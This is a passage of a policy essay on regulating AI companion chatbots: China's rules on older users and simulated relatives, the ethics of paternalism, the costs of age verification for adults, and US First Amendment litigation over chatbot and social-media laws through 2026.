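China's draft rules, published in December 2025, would have restricted older users more than any American chatbot law does. In Geopolitechs' translation, Article 13 would have forbidden providers to simulate an older user's relatives, or people with "specific relationships" to that user. Article 11 would have required older users, like minors, to give a guardian's contact details when they signed up. Yet Article 6 encouraged companies to develop AI companionship for older people.

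The final text appears to have dropped the ban. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, the adopted article on older users requires only guidance, warnings and help, and the prohibition on virtual family members covers only minors.

Supporters of the ban had a serious argument. An 80-year-old whose son has died may come to spend her evenings with an AI copy of him. The company that runs the service earns more the longer she grieves, and it can have the copy ask her for money. If her memory is failing, she may forget that she is talking to a copy. Her surviving children may also visit less because she seems content.

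The argument against banning older people from using simulations of the dead is that they are adults. If a woman of 50 may talk to a simulation of her late husband, it is hard to say why a woman of 75 may not, when she is just as sane and has probably thought more about death. The older woman may find it comforting or merely interesting, or give it up after a week. Under an age-based ban, the state would trust her to vote, sign contracts and refuse surgery, but not to decide whether to use a simulation. She may also have fewer other people to talk to than a younger person, since many of her friends have died.

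Philosophers distinguish between soft and hard paternalism. *Soft paternalism* interferes with a choice only if the person doesn't understand it or isn't making it freely. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. A passer-by who has no time to warn him may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. *Hard paternalism* would stop him even if he knew the bridge was unsafe and still wanted to cross. The adopted Chinese duties towards older users are mostly soft, since a warning helps someone choose. The draft ban was soft for a woman who believed she was talking to her son, but hard for one who knew she was talking to an AI.

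The two women differ in their understanding, and age is a poor guide to that. In a Chinese university journal article on the precise regulation of human-like AI, Dong and Wang (2026) criticize the adopted Measures for dividing vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose adding a person's mental condition. This would fit the woman who thinks her son is alive much better than age does, but a provider would need to know about her condition and usually can't.

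A conduct rule would avoid the difficulty. It could forbid providers to simulate a user's relative unless the user had asked for it and the service regularly made clear that it was software. The rule would prohibit a simulated son that a family arranged without telling his mother, but it would still allow a simulation that a widow requested out of curiosity. It wouldn't settle what to do about someone with advanced dementia who can't remember the explanation. Somebody who knows that person has to decide, as they already do about the person's medicine and money.

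The two sides partly start from different assumptions. Xin (2026) compares Chinese and American rules on artificial intimacy and finds that American laws let users choose the form of such relationships and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. China's draft rules treated users as vulnerable within the relationship and tried to protect their ties to family and society. Xin's account of American law fits California's treatment of adults better than its treatment of children, because Adam's Law intervenes a great deal on children's behalf.

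### Adults who have to prove their age

The programmer has a passport and a job, so an age check takes him two minutes and carries some risk that the document leaks. Other adults lose more. A 19-year-old is likely to fail a facial age estimate, and someone without current ID may then have no other way to prove their age. A woman who wants to ask how to leave a violent husband, or a man without legal residence who wants to know his rights, may not want to show a company ID first. They could use the children's version, but it may refuse to discuss the subjects they need to ask about.

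A rule that protects vulnerable children can burden vulnerable adults the most. Cryptographic proofs would not much help someone who is afraid of any check and doesn't trust an explanation of how it works.

### Free speech in American courts

In the United States, these losses also raise constitutional questions. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it. *Intermediate scrutiny* is easier to pass because the interest need only be important and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

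In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down, seven to two. The majority held that games are speech, that children have free-speech rights too, and that a state can't invent a new category of forbidden speech for them. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. The state also had not restricted other violent media, and the industry's voluntary ratings were already keeping most children from buying the games. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result, but his opinion could help defend a chatbot law. He warned against assuming that new technology is just like the old, since playing a violent game might be very different from reading a violent book.

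*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) had the opposite outcome. Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep such material from minors and that checking ages burdens adults only incidentally. Commentators now dispute how far the ruling reaches. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* argues that it isn't confined to pornography and helps states that want to regulate chatbots. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *netchoice*, a series of Techdirt blog posts, also expect the ruling to be applied more widely, but regard that as a disaster.

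Lower courts disagreed throughout 2026, mostly in cases about social media.

- In February, a federal judge blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for users under 16 while the case continued, as Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, reports.
- In June, a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio's law restricting minors, according to Masnick and Gellis.
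- The same month, another judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules but let the state require a dashboard on which parents can monitor a child's account (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) describes the split).
- In August, a judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalized feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not protected speech, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, explains.

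More rulings are coming. Meta, TikTok and Google are challenging California's limits on social media features for children, which take effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). The trade group NetChoice has sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). Another suit challenges Utah's app-store age checks (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Utah’s App Store Age Gate Law Hit With First Amendment Lawsuit*). The Utah case matters for AI because California's chatbot rules rely on similar age signals.

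For chatbots, courts must first decide whether the output is speech at all. After a 14-year-old Florida boy killed himself, his mother sued Character.AI, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. A commentator in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* points out that users also have a right to receive information, and without it a government could dictate what chatbots say about gender or marriage. In 2025 the judge let the main claims proceed and was cautious about treating the output as protected speech at that stage. The parties have since agreed to settle, which leaves the question open, according to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*. The law firm Jones Walker expected decisive rulings in other AI cases in late 2026.

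No reported decision yet settles whether a state may restrict companion chatbots for minors, and the clearest 2026 ruling on a law about AI output does little to answer that question. Minnesota banned AI tools that make nude images of real people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued five days before the law took effect. In September, a judge let the state enforce the law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that xAI lost mainly because it had waited so long to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed.

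Some duties look more likely than others to survive in court. Requiring chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI is probably safe, since courts seem to be judging AI disclosure rules by the more lenient standard for commercial speech, according to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*. An age check before sexual conversations is close to the rule upheld in *Paxton*. The Virginia ruling weighs against time limits. New York's protective default may be the hardest to defend, because it withholds a chatbot's "personal opinions", which are neither obscene nor illegal, from adults until they prove their age. A judge who followed *Brown* would ask why a less restrictive rule wouldn't be enough. If a court struck down the default, the state might have to return to a knowledge standard.

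### Which losses can researchers measure?

Researchers can measure much of what people lose under these rules. They can randomly assign teenagers to keep or lose an assistant, then compare the two groups' test scores and loneliness. A provider could ask a random sample of adults for proof of age and record how many give up and which ones. If 5 percent of all adults left but 30 percent of those asking about domestic violence did, a legislature would know that its rule was driving away people it did not mean to exclude.

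Such figures also make the trade-offs explicit. Suppose a time limit prevents one serious injury for every 50,000 hours of useful tutoring it cuts off. Most people would accept that. They might not at 50 million hours, and somewhere in between they would disagree with each other, even if they agreed on the numbers.

Other losses can't be judged by numbers in the same way. A survey can measure how much older people resent being told whom they may talk to, but a competent woman's right to decide doesn't depend on how many of her neighbors would mind losing it. The same is true of the right to ask a question anonymously. If a 16-year-old wants to keep her conversations and her father wants them deleted, a trial could show which choice leaves her less lonely a year later, but not which of them should get to choose.
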